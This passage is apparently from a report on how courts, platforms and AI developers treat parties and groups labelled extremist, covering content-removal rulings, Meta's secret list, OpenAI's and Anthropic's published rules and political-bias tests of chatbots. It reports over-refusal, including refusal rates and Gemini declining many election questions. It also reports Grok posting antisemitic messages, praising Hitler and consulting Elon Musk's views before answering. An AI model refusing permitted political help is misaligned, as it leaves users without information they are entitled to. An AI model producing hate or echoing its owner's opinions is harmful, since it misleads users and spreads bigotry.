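The September case concerned people's right to have search engines remove certain links about them. France's data protection authority had fined Google €100,000 for refusing to remove such links from its sites worldwide. The court held that Google must remove them from its versions for all EU countries and discourage users in the EU from reaching them another way. EU law did not require Google to remove them worldwide, but a national authority could order worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

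In October the court decided a case brought by Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician, after a Facebook user called her a "corrupt oaf" and her party "fascist". The court held that EU law does not prevent a national court from ordering a platform to remove an unlawful post and equivalent posts worldwide, within the limits of international law. Vazquez (2020) objected that such blunt decisions apply one society's values across global platforms without enough thought for the effects.

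Neither case involved an official finding of extremism. Still, how safe it is to let a court order worldwide removal depends on the court. If Austria may use this power against an insult, Russia will argue that it may use it against the opposition.

### Navalny's voting app

The Moscow ruling of June 2021 against Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation soon affected two American companies, Apple and Google. Their app stores carried an app from Navalny's team that recommended, in each district, the candidate most likely to beat the ruling party. Russian officials called the app illegal and threatened to prosecute the companies' employees in Russia. On 17 September 2021, the first of three days of voting in the parliamentary election, both companies removed the app from their Russian stores.

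The app stayed available in other countries, where it was useful to very few voters. Technically, Apple and Google did what Twitter had done with Besseres Hannover, withholding something in one country because that country had declared the organisation behind it illegal. Both blocks were narrow, but the Russian finding failed almost every item on the checklist for sound judgments.

In the companies' defence, they could not treat this as a question of principle, because their staff might have gone to prison. But the case shows that a company that follows local law everywhere will sometimes help a government win an election. An AI developer with an office in such a country would face the same threat to its staff.

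### Facebook's list of dangerous organisations

Platforms also remove a great deal of content under their own rules, without being ordered to. Facebook's policy on dangerous organisations is the closest precedent for an assistant with a built-in view of extremist groups, because it relies on a list of names. Facebook had kept the list secret, but the American news site The Intercept obtained it in 2021. Facebook sorted the entries into hate, crime, terrorism, militarised social movements and violent non-state actors, and used three tiers to determine how strictly it limited speech about each entry. The thousands of entries ranged from terrorists and drug cartels to rebel armies and musical acts, according to The Intercept (2023).

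Meta, Facebook's parent company, reduced the three tiers to two in January 2024. Tier 1 of the current policy, *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*, contains terrorist, hate and criminal organisations. It expressly includes groups the United States lists as foreign terrorist organisations, and the people and groups on two related American lists. Users may not glorify these groups, support them or speak for them, and Meta also removes references whose purpose is unclear.

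Tier 2 contains armed groups that fight soldiers without deliberately targeting civilians, groups that are preparing for violence, and some groups that repeatedly engage in hateful conduct but have not advocated violence. Users may not glorify these groups, speak for them or give them material help. Meta also forbids passing on a group's official statements without comment, but only for groups in Tier 1.

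Meta's policy allows news reporting, condemnation, neutral discussion, and debate about the human rights of listed people. But users have to make their intentions clear, or Meta removes the post.

Meta describes its process as "agnostic to region or ideology" in *Our Approach To Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*, a page it updated in October 2026. According to the page, a group can come off Meta's list if it has changed its behaviour, but not while it is on any of the three American lists.

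If Meta applies the policy as written, a user in Dresden cannot praise Antifa Ost's attacks or relay its statements on Facebook, because the American secretary of state put the group on a list. The German interior ministry, which knows the group better, thought the danger from it had recently fallen. The German intelligence service's findings about the AfD have no effect under the policy.

This arrangement exists partly because Meta must obey the American ban on material support for listed groups. But Meta has chosen to defer further than its government requires by also banning glorification, since Americans may lawfully praise a listed group if they act independently of it.

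Meta still does not publish the list. It argues that doing so would create security and legal risks and help the groups evade enforcement. That concern is reasonable for a drug cartel, but the secrecy means that a user whose post is removed cannot check whether the group is listed, or on whose judgment.

### Two corrections from the Oversight Board

The Oversight Board, a panel that Meta set up to review its decisions, has repeatedly found that the policy restricted legitimate speech. Two of its rulings are directly relevant to AI assistants.

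One Oversight Board case concerned Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the PKK, who has been in a Turkish prison since 1999. An Instagram user in the United States posted his picture and invited people to discuss his solitary confinement. Facebook removed the post as support for a dangerous person. After the Board took up the case, the company found internal guidance, mislaid for three years, that allowed users to discuss a listed person's prison conditions.

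In July 2021 the Board overturned the removal. According to the legal database CYRILLA, the Board again asked the company to publish the list, or at least examples from it, and called for figures on how often moderators made mistakes.

The other, an opinion from March 2024, concerned the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr". Meta had been removing the word whenever it referred to someone on the list, and no other word or phrase led to more removals. The Board objected that "shaheed" has several meanings and often appears in news reports and neutral discussion. It advised Meta to remove such posts only if they contained signs of violence or broke another rule, and Meta largely agreed. According to The Intercept, Meta had already admitted internally in 2023 that the policy removed more speech than the company intended.

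A developer could easily repeat both mistakes. An assistant that reacts to names on a list might refuse to explain how Turkey treats Öcalan, or assume that anyone who writes "shaheed" supports terrorism.

### When courts told Facebook to carry a party

German and Italian judges can take constitutional rights into account in disputes between private parties, especially when one side is much more powerful. Several organisations that Facebook had excluded used this to sue the company, with conflicting results:

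| Date | Court | Organisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Federal Constitutional Court, Germany | The Third Way | Facebook must restore the page until the election |
| December 2019 | Court of Rome, single judge | CasaPound | Facebook must restore the page |
| February 2020 | Court of Rome, another section | Forza Nuova | Facebook may exclude it |
| April 2020 | Court of Rome, appeal panel | CasaPound | The order to restore stands |
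| June 2020 | Higher Regional Court, Dresden | Ein Prozent | Facebook may exclude it |
| December 2022 | Court of Rome, full trial | CasaPound | Facebook may exclude it after all |

In January 2019, the Third Way, a small far-right party, shared an article that associated asylum seekers with violence and crime. Facebook judged the article to be hate speech and stopped the party from posting for 30 days. When the party objected, Facebook disabled its profile. The lower courts refused to intervene, but four days before Germans voted in the European election, the Constitutional Court ordered Facebook to restore access until the election was over.

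The Federal Constitutional Court (2019) did not decide whether Facebook was entitled to exclude the Third Way party, but compared the harm each possible mistake would do. If the Court wrongly refused the party's request, the party would lose an essential way of reaching voters, on a service with more than 30 million monthly users in Germany. If the Court wrongly granted it, Facebook would have to host the party's page for a few days longer than it should. Saxony's intelligence service lists the party under right-wing extremism (Verfassungsschutz Sachsen, 2025), but the Court's summary of its reasons does not mention any such finding.

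Ein Prozent, a right-wing association, lost its case against Facebook at the Oberlandesgericht Dresden (2020). The court agreed that Facebook had a near-monopoly and might misuse it, but also considered that Facebook could be liable for what hate organisations posted and that other users might leave if it had to tolerate them. It concluded that a platform may exclude such organisations and their supporters as long as it doesn't act arbitrarily. Judges can fully review whether a group fits the platform's definition. A few months later, in *Zulässige Profil-Sperrung auf sozialem Netzwerk* (2020), the Landgericht Augsburg allowed a platform to penalise support for the Identitarian movement even though no authority had banned the movement.

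In July 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) ruled that platforms may set stricter standards than the criminal law but need an objective reason for each penalty. Under the ruling, platforms must promptly tell users why they removed a post and let them respond, and must hear users before suspending an account (Tuchtfeld, 2024, *Case law on content moderation and freedom of expression*).

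The Italian dispute was more confused. In September 2019 Facebook closed the page of CasaPound, a neo-fascist movement with about 240,000 followers on the platform. A judge in Rome ordered the company to restore the page or pay €800 a day. Arena (2020) reported in *Rome Commercial Court enjoins Facebook to reactivate CasaPound Italia's account* that the judge considered Facebook so important to political life that it had to respect political pluralism. She also held that it had no authority to decide whether a movement's aims were compatible with the constitution. CasaPound had been lawfully active since 2009, and she thought it should keep its page unless a court found against it. Her reasoning resembles the German party privilege, applied to a private company.

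Two months later another judge at the same court, Silvia Albano, let Facebook exclude Forza Nuova, a neo-fascist party, ruling that international law does not protect hate speech. Then an appeal panel upheld the CasaPound order. Facebook had argued that it did not matter whether the organisation was legal in Italy. The Court of Rome (2020) rejected this, holding that a contract cannot exclude associations that the constitution protects. But the panel gave parties no special status and applied the same limits to every user.

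The full trial came before Albano, whom CasaPound twice tried to have removed from the case. In December 2022 she revoked the order, citing posts honouring fascist leaders and protests where CasaPound members had joined in threats against Roma families. In her view, Facebook was legally obliged, not just allowed, to remove such content once it knew about it. She made each side pay its own costs, partly because different sections of her court had contradicted each other, according to the Tribunale di Roma (2022).

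CasaPound also complained that Facebook had restored its page only in Italy, and demanded more than €750,000 in penalties for this. Facebook had used geoblocking in the opposite way to Twitter, banning the movement under its own rules everywhere except Italy.

American courts reject free-speech claims against platforms, since the constitutional right binds only the government. Dutch judges have come close to endorsing deference. In 2020 an Amsterdam court upheld Facebook's removal of two pages under its COVID-19 policy. It held that society could expect the company to follow official guidelines unless these were "evidently incorrect", in Tuchtfeld's translation. A developer could cite that ruling in favour of adopting official findings about political parties. However, an agency that assesses parties may be judging its own minister's electoral rivals, which health authorities do not normally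 do.

### What changes when an assistant writes the answer

A platform can display an AfD post without taking a position on it, but an assistant that summarises the party's programme has to choose every word, including whether to use "extremist". American law reflects this difference. Section 230, the statute that protects platforms from most lawsuits over moderation, covers only content "provided by another", as Tuchtfeld notes, and an assistant's answer does not obviously qualify. The developer therefore bears more responsibility for the answer than Facebook does for a post, and has a better claim to control it.

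This weakens the analogy with the German and Italian orders. The Third Way had a contract with Facebook and material that Facebook could restore. The AfD has no contract with somebody else's assistant, and when an assistant refuses to write a speech, there is nothing to restore. A refusal also harms the user less. The Third Way lost access to an audience shortly before an election, but an AfD supporter whose assistant refuses to draft a speech can write and post one the same evening.

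The comparison is closer when voters use an assistant to find out which parties exist and what they propose. If the assistant leaves the AfD out, the party loses access to those voters, much as the Third Way did. These cases are therefore a stronger argument against withholding information about a party than against refusing to write its campaign material, even though both treat the party worse.

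#### Omissions that nobody notices

CasaPound and the press knew within a day that its page was gone. When an assistant omits a party from an overview, the user doesn't know what a complete answer would have contained, and the party never hears about the omission. The safeguards that the BGH imposed on Facebook would do little here, because people can only contest a decision they know about.

Twitter's practice of showing the block and the request behind it is therefore even more important for an assistant, but harder to copy. Twitter withheld an existing account, which its system could label automatically. An assistant would have to recognise that it is leaving something out and tell the user, as OpenAI has promised in its published rules. A useful notice would name the law or order involved, so that the user could look it up. A user who sees only "I can't help with that" doesn't know whether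 a court, a government or the company is responsible.

Secret lists are a bigger problem in an AI assistant than on a platform because users are less likely to detect them. Facebook users whose posts are removed can compare their experiences and sometimes work out which groups are listed. If a developer trained an assistant to follow a similar list, the only sign might be a slightly colder tone or a shorter answer. If the developer copied Meta's criteria, it would also adopt the American government's choices, and a user in Dresden would have no way of knowing.

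#### Private conversations

A post can reach millions of people, and its opponents can answer it in public, while an assistant's answer normally reaches one person. This makes some restrictions less necessary, since explaining a banned group's ideas to one curious reader does not recruit large numbers of people. But nobody else is there to correct a mistake. If an assistant wrongly tells a million people, one at a time, that a court has banned the AfD, journalists have no public post to challenge.

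Meta removes ambiguous posts because its moderators usually cannot ask the author what was meant. If a user asks an AI assistant for the PKK's flag without giving a reason, the assistant can ask whether it is for a school lesson or a demonstration. The user may lie, but the assistant still has more information than a moderator looking at a picture, so it should not copy Meta's default.

#### Finding out where the user is

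The experts in the Yahoo case thought that even careful location checks would miss about one French user in ten. Location technology has improved since 2000, but users can still hide their location with a VPN. Many people also use an AI assistant through another company's product, so the model's developer may see only the location of that company's server. The language of a question doesn't reliably identify the user's country either, because someone who writes in German may live in Austria or Switzerland.

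Geoblocking is practical for an assistant only in a few cases, such as requests to draw an emblem that is illegal in Germany. Most answers about a party don't need it. For example, an assistant can tell users in every country, in the same words, that a Cologne court suspended the AfD's "confirmed extremist" label in February 2026.

A government that wants an opponent left unmentioned will not be satisfied if an assistant attributes the extremist label to the government. In 2021 Russians could see that Navalny's app had disappeared from the stores, and the foreign press reported it the same day. If voters had been asking an assistant which candidate to support, officials could have demanded that it stop mentioning his recommendations. If the developer had complied without a notice, most users would have received a different answer without knowing that anything had been removed.

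## What do AI companies' published rules say?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most detailed rules for their assistants, but neither company's rules address parties that a state has classified as extremist but not banned. Their general rules on politics support reporting the classification with attribution and helping the party's supporters as readily as anyone else. The rules are less clear about whether an assistant should mention the classification unasked, and OpenAI makes an exception for whatever local law requires.

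A model specification, or model spec, is a document that describes what a company wants its AI models to do. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers around the world have begun to publish them, but that there is little independent guidance on how to write one. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow its own spec, so only tests can show how an assistant treats a political party.

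### Who can change OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's document is the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gives each instruction one of five levels of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one:

- **Root:** fixed rules that no instruction in a conversation can switch off.
- **System:** rules that OpenAI can vary by product or by type of user, for example for teenagers.
- **Developer:** instructions from businesses that build their own products on OpenAI's models.
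- **User:** instructions from the person in the conversation, and defaults that give way only to an explicit instruction.
- **Guideline:** defaults that context alone can change. Someone who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that objectivity is only a user-level default, so developers can explicitly override it without breaking the rule. An AfD branch could therefore build a campaign chatbot that argues only for the AfD, and a charity could build one that calls the party extremist in every answer. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose in its own products, such as ChatGPT. A hidden instruction to give AfD supporters weaker help would break that promise.

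The newest version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026 and is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found that the most general commitments, which OpenAI calls red lines, are unchanged from the previous version and that the order of authority is essentially the same. But OpenAI now puts more emphasis on preventing violations of "applicable laws" when it explains what root-level rules are for. That changes little for a question about the AfD in Germany, where the law leaves the company so much freedom, though it could change more in a country that outlaws its opposition.

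### The objective point of view

Under the Spec's rule on objectivity, the assistant should describe the significant views on a disputed question and weigh them by the evidence. On moral questions, it normally gives context, such as laws and social norms, without taking a stance. The exception is fundamental human rights violations, which it should not present as open to debate.

The exception works well for slavery or genocide. It is harder to apply to the AfD's proposed bans on minarets and on headscarves in public institutions, which the Cologne judges held to violate human dignity. Swiss voters banned new minarets in 2009, and the European Court of Human Rights has upheld several headscarf bans in public institutions. To decide whether the AfD's proposals fall under the exception, an assistant would have to choose between these standards, and the Spec gives no guidance on how to do so.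 The safer reading is that the assistant should report the finding and attribute it to the German court.

Under a related rule, the assistant should present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion when a user wants them. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists this rule at user level too. One of OpenAI's examples permits an argument in favour of Stalin. An assistant that will argue for a dictator responsible for millions of deaths has little reason to refuse to set out the case for a legal party with seats in the Bundestag. A campaign speech can help a party win power, whereas Stalin is dead and cannot benefit from the argument, but OpenAI also allows general political persuasion. It does not allow content designed to manipulate particular individuals or demographic groups. A speech for an AfD rally would therefore be acceptable, while messages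 written to exploit the fears of elderly widows in Magdeburg would not. The same would be true for the Social Democrats (SPD).

The October 2026 version may change how the model answers whether the AfD is extremist. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, the model can now take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. A user who asks "Is the AfD extremist?" has arguably asked it to take a side. If it does, its own judgment could contradict the intelligence service as easily as agree with it. Constantin also mentions new guidance on following social norms, but it is hard to say what the social norm about the AfD is in Saxony-Anhalt, where it is the largest party.

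In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The question "Why did Germany ban the AfD?" rests on a false premise, which the assistant should correct before answering.

### Agendas "that promote violence"

The rule that comes closest to addressing official findings of extremism is a root-level one from OpenAI, which forbids the assistant to praise, endorse or aid "extremist agendas that promote violence" but lets it discuss them factually or critically. A German classification as extremist does not require violence, so the rule does not cover the AfD or the German Communist Party merely because the intelligence service has classified them. It also does not cover Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation or the "international LGBT movement", although Russian courts have ruled both extremist.

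OpenAI's rule does cover the PKK's armed struggle. The Islamist movement Hizb ut-Tahrir is a harder case. It calls itself non-violent, but the British government banned it for promoting terrorism after it praised Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. The rule does not refer to any government's list, so the assistant has to judge for itself whether a group promotes violence. The rule also does not specify when the words of a few members count as the agenda of a whole party, a question the Strasbourg judges discussed at length. The Munich court's evidence against the Bavarian AfD included chat-group talk of a violent overthrow, but an assistant that treated this as the party's agenda would go further than the courts have.

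OpenAI's examples for this rule that name a group are all about ISIS. In one, a user is thinking of joining, and the approved answer warns that many countries have designated ISIS a terrorist organisation, naming the United States, the United Nations and the European Union. This is close to full attribution but lacks dates. In another, a user asks about ISIS, and the approved answer calls it "a designated terrorist organization" without saying who designated it. The omission matters little here, because even governments that disagree on most things agree about ISIS. For Antifa Ost, on which American and German officials differed, the name of the designating government would be the most important part of the answer. Mowshowitz complained that many of the examples added in October 2026 have obvious answers and do not teach the model what to do in difficult cases, and the same is true of the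 ISIS examples.

In practice, a different root-level rule is more likely to limit an AfD speech. The assistant may not produce content that demeans or dehumanises people because of their religion, race or similar characteristics. This rule applies to the words of a speech, whichever party it is for. The assistant could write a passage in favour of stricter border controls, but not one comparing Muslims to vermin.

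OpenAI's rules also say that if a request might serve an illegal purpose but the user's intent is unclear, the assistant should normally assume good intentions and help. It should never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. So if a user wants a picture of the PKK's flag, ChatGPT should not ask whether it is for a lesson or a demonstration. This spares innocent users from being questioned, but it gives up one advantage an assistant has over a platform's moderators, which is that it can ask users what they intend.

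### Adapting ChatGPT to a country

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) explains how far the company will adapt its models for governments that want a local version. At the time, OpenAI was piloting one for students in Estonia, built around the national curriculum. Localisation may change language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". When the law requires an omission, ChatGPT must tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. It must also identify any additions.

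In Germany, this means ChatGPT could discuss the AfD in a more formal tone, but could not give the intelligence service's findings more weight for users in Berlin than for users in Boston. No German law requires ChatGPT to omit anything about a party classified as extremist, so it would not need to notify users of an omission. In Russia, media must state that Navalny's foundation is banned. If a version of ChatGPT complied with a similar duty, it would have to mark the statement as an addition so that users could see which words came from the state.

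Under the Model Spec, localisation must not override any principle above guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". This exception is the weak point, because OpenAI does not limit it to laws that respect human rights or to laws passed by democracies. Read on its own, it would allow level 5 on the scale of deference wherever a government wrote its demand into a statute.

The Spec's red lines, however, rule out using OpenAI's models for persecution, mass surveillance or "eroding participation in civic processes". If Russia ordered OpenAI to make ChatGPT hide the opposition's voting recommendations before an election, as it pressed Apple and Google to remove Navalny's app, OpenAI could cite the exception to justify complying or the red lines to justify refusing. The published rules do not specify which would prevail, or what happens when a law forbids the notice as well as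 the information.

These promises are firmest for products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. OpenAI encourages companies that build on its models, and organisations that buy ChatGPT for their members, to follow the same principles but does not require them to. A version that a ministry buys for schools may therefore have weaker protection than the ordinary ChatGPT on a pupil's phone, even though the government has more influence over the school version.

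### Anthropic's constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its assistant, Claude. It relies less on rules than OpenAI's document does and more on what Mowshowitz calls character and virtue. On politics, it compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people on all sides and keeps personal opinions out of the work. The constitution says Claude should use neutral terms, give balanced information on contested questions and be able to make the best case for views it doesn't hold.

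The comparison is more complicated in Germany, where judges and civil servants must be impartial between parties but also owe loyalty to the free democratic basic order. They can lose their jobs for belonging to an extremist party. A German reader could therefore take the passage as support for militant democracy, though Anthropic probably meant the comparison to cover only impartiality.

The constitution also warns against false balance. Claude's reticence is meant for questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly. For example, it should state that a court suspended the AfD's "confirmed extremist" label in February 2026, without softening this for either side. But it would be odd for an assistant to treat as settled whether the party as a whole wants to abolish the constitutional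 order, since the intelligence service and the Cologne judges have so far disagreed about this after reading the same evidence.

The passages on power are less directly relevant but more interesting. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to help anyone gain or use power illegitimately, and names three things to look at:

- whether people acquire power through a process widely recognised as fair
- whether the power remains subject to real checks, such as courts and elections
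- whether they act openly or rely on concealment

Anthropic wrote these tests to help Claude judge requests for assistance, not official labels. When applied to a state that labels a party, they closely resemble the checklist for sound judgments. Unlike a German classification, the Russian ruling against Navalny's foundation was not subject to real checks, so Claude would have good grounds to report it without endorsing it.

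The same tests can be applied to the party. The AfD passes the first because it won its seats in fair elections. A supporter of militant democracy would apply the second and ask whether an AfD government would still allow courts and voters to check it. That is a legitimate question under Claude's constitution, which does not require Claude to accept a security agency's answer.

### Anthropic's paired-prompt test

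Anthropic also measures political neutrality, using pairs of requests on the same topic from opposite sides. One pair deals with Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. They include requests for persuasive essays, stories, jokes, analyses and opinions. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the answers on three points:

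- **Even-handedness:** whether both requests get equally helpful answers, with similar depth and strength of evidence. Three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether an answer acknowledges the other side's arguments.
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines to help.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, which Anthropic considered about equal. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Llama 4 also refused most often, in 9% of cases, compared with 3% to 5% for the Claude models and almost 0% for Grok. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, more than any other model.

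Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the comparison was not quite fair even then. The Claude models ran with Anthropic's standard instructions, which called for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any such instructions. Anthropic acknowledged that these instructions can noticeably change the results. The grading looks more reliable. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the same answers for even-handedness, its grades matched Claude's 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time.

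The more serious limitation for a German reader is that Anthropic's test deals mainly with American politics and covers only single answers to short requests. Anthropic says it did not assess other countries. No state agency has classified either of the two main American parties as extremist, so the test did not cover that situation. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. OpenAI found moderate bias in answers to emotionally charged prompts, mostly personal opinions, uneven coverage or inflammatory language.

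### Should the AfD and the SPD score as equal?

Suppose somebody adapted Anthropic's test to Germany and paired "argue for the AfD" with "argue for the SPD". If the user wants a persuasive essay, the two answers should score as equal. A persuasive writer picks the best available arguments for a client and has no reason to make the AfD's essay shorter, duller or less well researched. Anthropic says it wants Claude to describe each side in terms that side would recognise.

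Two other passages by Anthropic make this less certain. In one, Claude should provide the best case for "most viewpoints", but Anthropic does not list the exceptions. The other is a character trait Anthropic has used in training, which commits Claude not to write rhetoric that could serve as political advertising or propaganda. A model that took this trait literally would refuse to write speeches for either party, which is even-handed but unhelpful, and the test would count two refusals. However, Anthropic revises these traits regularly, and the test includes requests for persuasive essays, which suggests that Anthropic wants Claude to help with them.

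Caveats are harder to judge. Suppose Claude notes in the AfD essay that courts have allowed the intelligence service to treat the party as a suspected case of extremism, but adds no similar caveat to the SPD essay. A grader would probably mark the pair as uneven. But the SPD has no such classification to report, so the difference could come from the facts rather than the model. Making the essays match would require leaving out the AfD's classification or inventing a drawback for the SPD. If a user asked how each party relates to the constitution, it would be wrong to reach the same conclusion about both.

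The AfD–SPD pair alone cannot separate political bias from deference to the state. A better test would add a second pair, matching the AfD with a left-wing party that the state also classifies as extremist, such as the German Communist Party. A model that mentions the classification for both parties is deferring consistently, while a model that mentions it for only one is biased against that party's side. The AfD–SPD pair also assumes that the SPD is the AfD's natural opposite, though the Greens or the Left Party would work equally well. With half a dozen parties to choose from, the choice of pairs affects the score.

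### Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral

Google asks Gemini to give balanced answers on political topics by default, while letting users request a particular point of view. During the 2024 elections, Google stopped Gemini from answering many election questions and sent users to Google Search instead. The restriction applied to all parties alike, so Google wasn't deferring to any state's view of a party. But a voter who wanted a summary of the AfD's programme got as little help from Gemini as they would at level 5.

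When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left and that it wanted Llama to be able to explain both sides of a contested issue. It reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics. The model did poorly in Anthropic's test seven months later, which suggests that a company's measurements of its own model depend heavily on the questions it chooses. Meta's announcement did not mention official findings of extremism, although the company enforces American terrorist lists on Facebook.

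xAI publishes the standing instructions that it gives Grok. In July 2025 they told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if these were well substantiated. The company removed that line after Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. When users then noticed that Grok was looking up Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, xAI told it to rely on its own independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. Musk had publicly endorsed the AfD the previous December, so the instruction had an obvious bearing on questions about that party. It also leaves little room for deferring to a state, since a model that must reach its own conclusion can report an agency's finding but has no reason to adopt it.

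Mistral, the largest French developer, agreed in January 2025 to let its assistant draw on reports by the news agency AFP. This gives the assistant a reputable source for a party's current legal status but does not determine how it should use that information. Constantin notes that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026.

### How much deference the rules support

The table applies each text to a party that is classified as extremist but lawful. The levels are inferences from general rules, since the companies did not write these texts with such parties in mind.

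| Text | Level it supports | Where it is silent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 | 1 for facts; 0 or 1 for speeches | When a finding is relevant enough to raise unasked; whose standard of human rights applies |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2026 | As above, but the model may give its own verdict if asked | Whether that verdict should take account of official findings |
| OpenAI's localisation policy | The same level in every country; up to 5 where the law demands it, with a notice | Which laws are too unjust to follow; what to do if the notice is illegal |
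| Anthropic's constitution | 1, with plain statements of legal status | Official labels as such |
| Anthropic's even-handedness standards | 1 for facts; 0 or 1 for persuasive writing | Which viewpoints fall outside "most"; politics outside the United States |
| Google's rules for Gemini | 0 or 1; in 2024, no answer to many election questions about any party | How to describe a classified party |
| Meta's aims for Llama 4 | 0 or 1 | Official findings of any kind |
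| xAI's instructions to Grok, July 2025 | 0 or 1, plus the model's own verdict | How much weight an official finding deserves as evidence |

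## How do assistants treat parties classified as extremist?

When researchers ask AI models for their opinions, most models agree with the AfD far less often than with the Greens or the Social Democrats (SPD). When asked what the AfD wants, the models answer about as accurately as they do for other parties. Neither result shows whether Germany's classification of the party affects the models' answers, because the parties differ in much more than their official status.

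### Agreement with the parties' positions

Most German tests use the Wahl-O-Mat, an online voting-advice tool run by the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb). Before an election, parties and voters answer "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" to the same 38 statements, and the tool calculates how well each voter matches each party. A statement earns a full point if the two answers are identical, half a point if only one is neutral, and nothing if they are opposite. The version for Saxony-Anhalt had passed a million uses two days before the state election, according to bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Landtagswahl in Sachsen-Anhalt erreicht 1 Million Nutzungen* (2026).

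Before that election, the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, a German newspaper, gave the 38 statements to 19 models six times each, with identical wording. Népszava's *Balra húznak az AI-modellek* (2026) reported that all but one of the models matched the Greens, the SPD and the Left Party much better than the other main parties. Claude Sonnet 5 matched the Greens at 86.8% and the AfD at 34.2%. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, matched the Greens and the left at above 80%. The exception was xAI's Grok 4.5, which matched the liberal FDP at 82.4% and the Christian Democrats (CDU) at 81.1%. It was also the only model to match the AfD at more than 50%.

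The newspaper turned the answers into an imaginary state parliament, in which the Greens came first with 39.5% and the AfD won no seats. In the real election the AfD won 43.8%. The imaginary shares fit a method that counts each of the 114 runs as one vote for the party it matches best. Forty-five votes would give the Greens 39.5%, and Grok's six would put the FDP just over the 5% threshold. Under this method, a party that came a close second in every run would get no votes, so the AfD's lack of seats exaggerates the difference.

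The CDU won no seats either, although no agency classifies it as extremist. The models agreed strongly with the Left Party, which the intelligence service monitored for years. Official suspicion of a party therefore does not reliably predict whether the models agree with it.

An earlier test found the same order. Before the federal election of 2025, Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *A Cautionary Tale About “Neutrally” Informative AI Tools*, put the 38 federal statements to ChatGPT 4o and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, five times each. On average, the three models matched the parties as follows:

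| Party | Average match |
|---|---|
| Greens | 79% |
| SPD | 77% |
| Left Party | 76% |
| BSW | 63% |
| CDU/CSU | 47% |
| FDP | 45% |
| AfD | 28% |

To get these answers, the researchers sometimes told ChatGPT to behave like a human, and they told DeepSeek V3 to take the role of a voter because it otherwise replied that an AI cannot give personal opinions. The percentages therefore describe opinions that many users would never see. *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, by Kurtulus and Kruspe, reports a similar comparison that included Grok.

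*GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024) used a much larger set of 418 statements from eleven German elections between 2021 and 2023. It tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, all now old, and the AfD had the lowest match with every one. The study counted refusals as "neutral", which pulls scores towards 50%. A model that refused every question would match any party with firm views at exactly 50%, so a model that often refuses can look more favourable to the AfD than one that rarely does.

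The same team tested how models respond when users identify themselves. When the prompt began "I am Friedrich Merz" and gave his party, age and profession, the match between the model's answers and his party, the CDU/CSU, rose by 8.7 percentage points. The match with the FDP and the AfD also rose, while the match with the SPD, the Greens and the Left fell. Telling the model "You are Friedrich Merz" had much the same effect. Answers generally moved towards the party of the politician named in the prompt. This behaviour accommodates the user, whereas an assistant at level 4 on the scale of deference would serve a classified party's supporters less well. But the test measured only agreement with statements, so it doesn't show whether a supporter who asked for a speech would get a worse one.

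The AfD's low match is partly due to the party's disagreement with nearly all the others. In *Das AfD-Paradox in Sachsen-Anhalt*, the economist Marcel Fratzscher (2026) sorted the Saxony-Anhalt statements into six policy areas and found the AfD far from the other parties' average in all six, and furthest on social questions. Anyone who broadly shares the other parties' views will therefore match the AfD poorly, whether or not they know about its classification.

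A similar leaning appears in the United States, where no agency has classified either main party. In June 2026 The Washington Post asked six models more than two dozen questions about American politics and limited each answer to 30 words. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, then judged whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. These are the shares of answers with only left-leaning arguments, as listed in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*:

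| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab, a right-wing social media site) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

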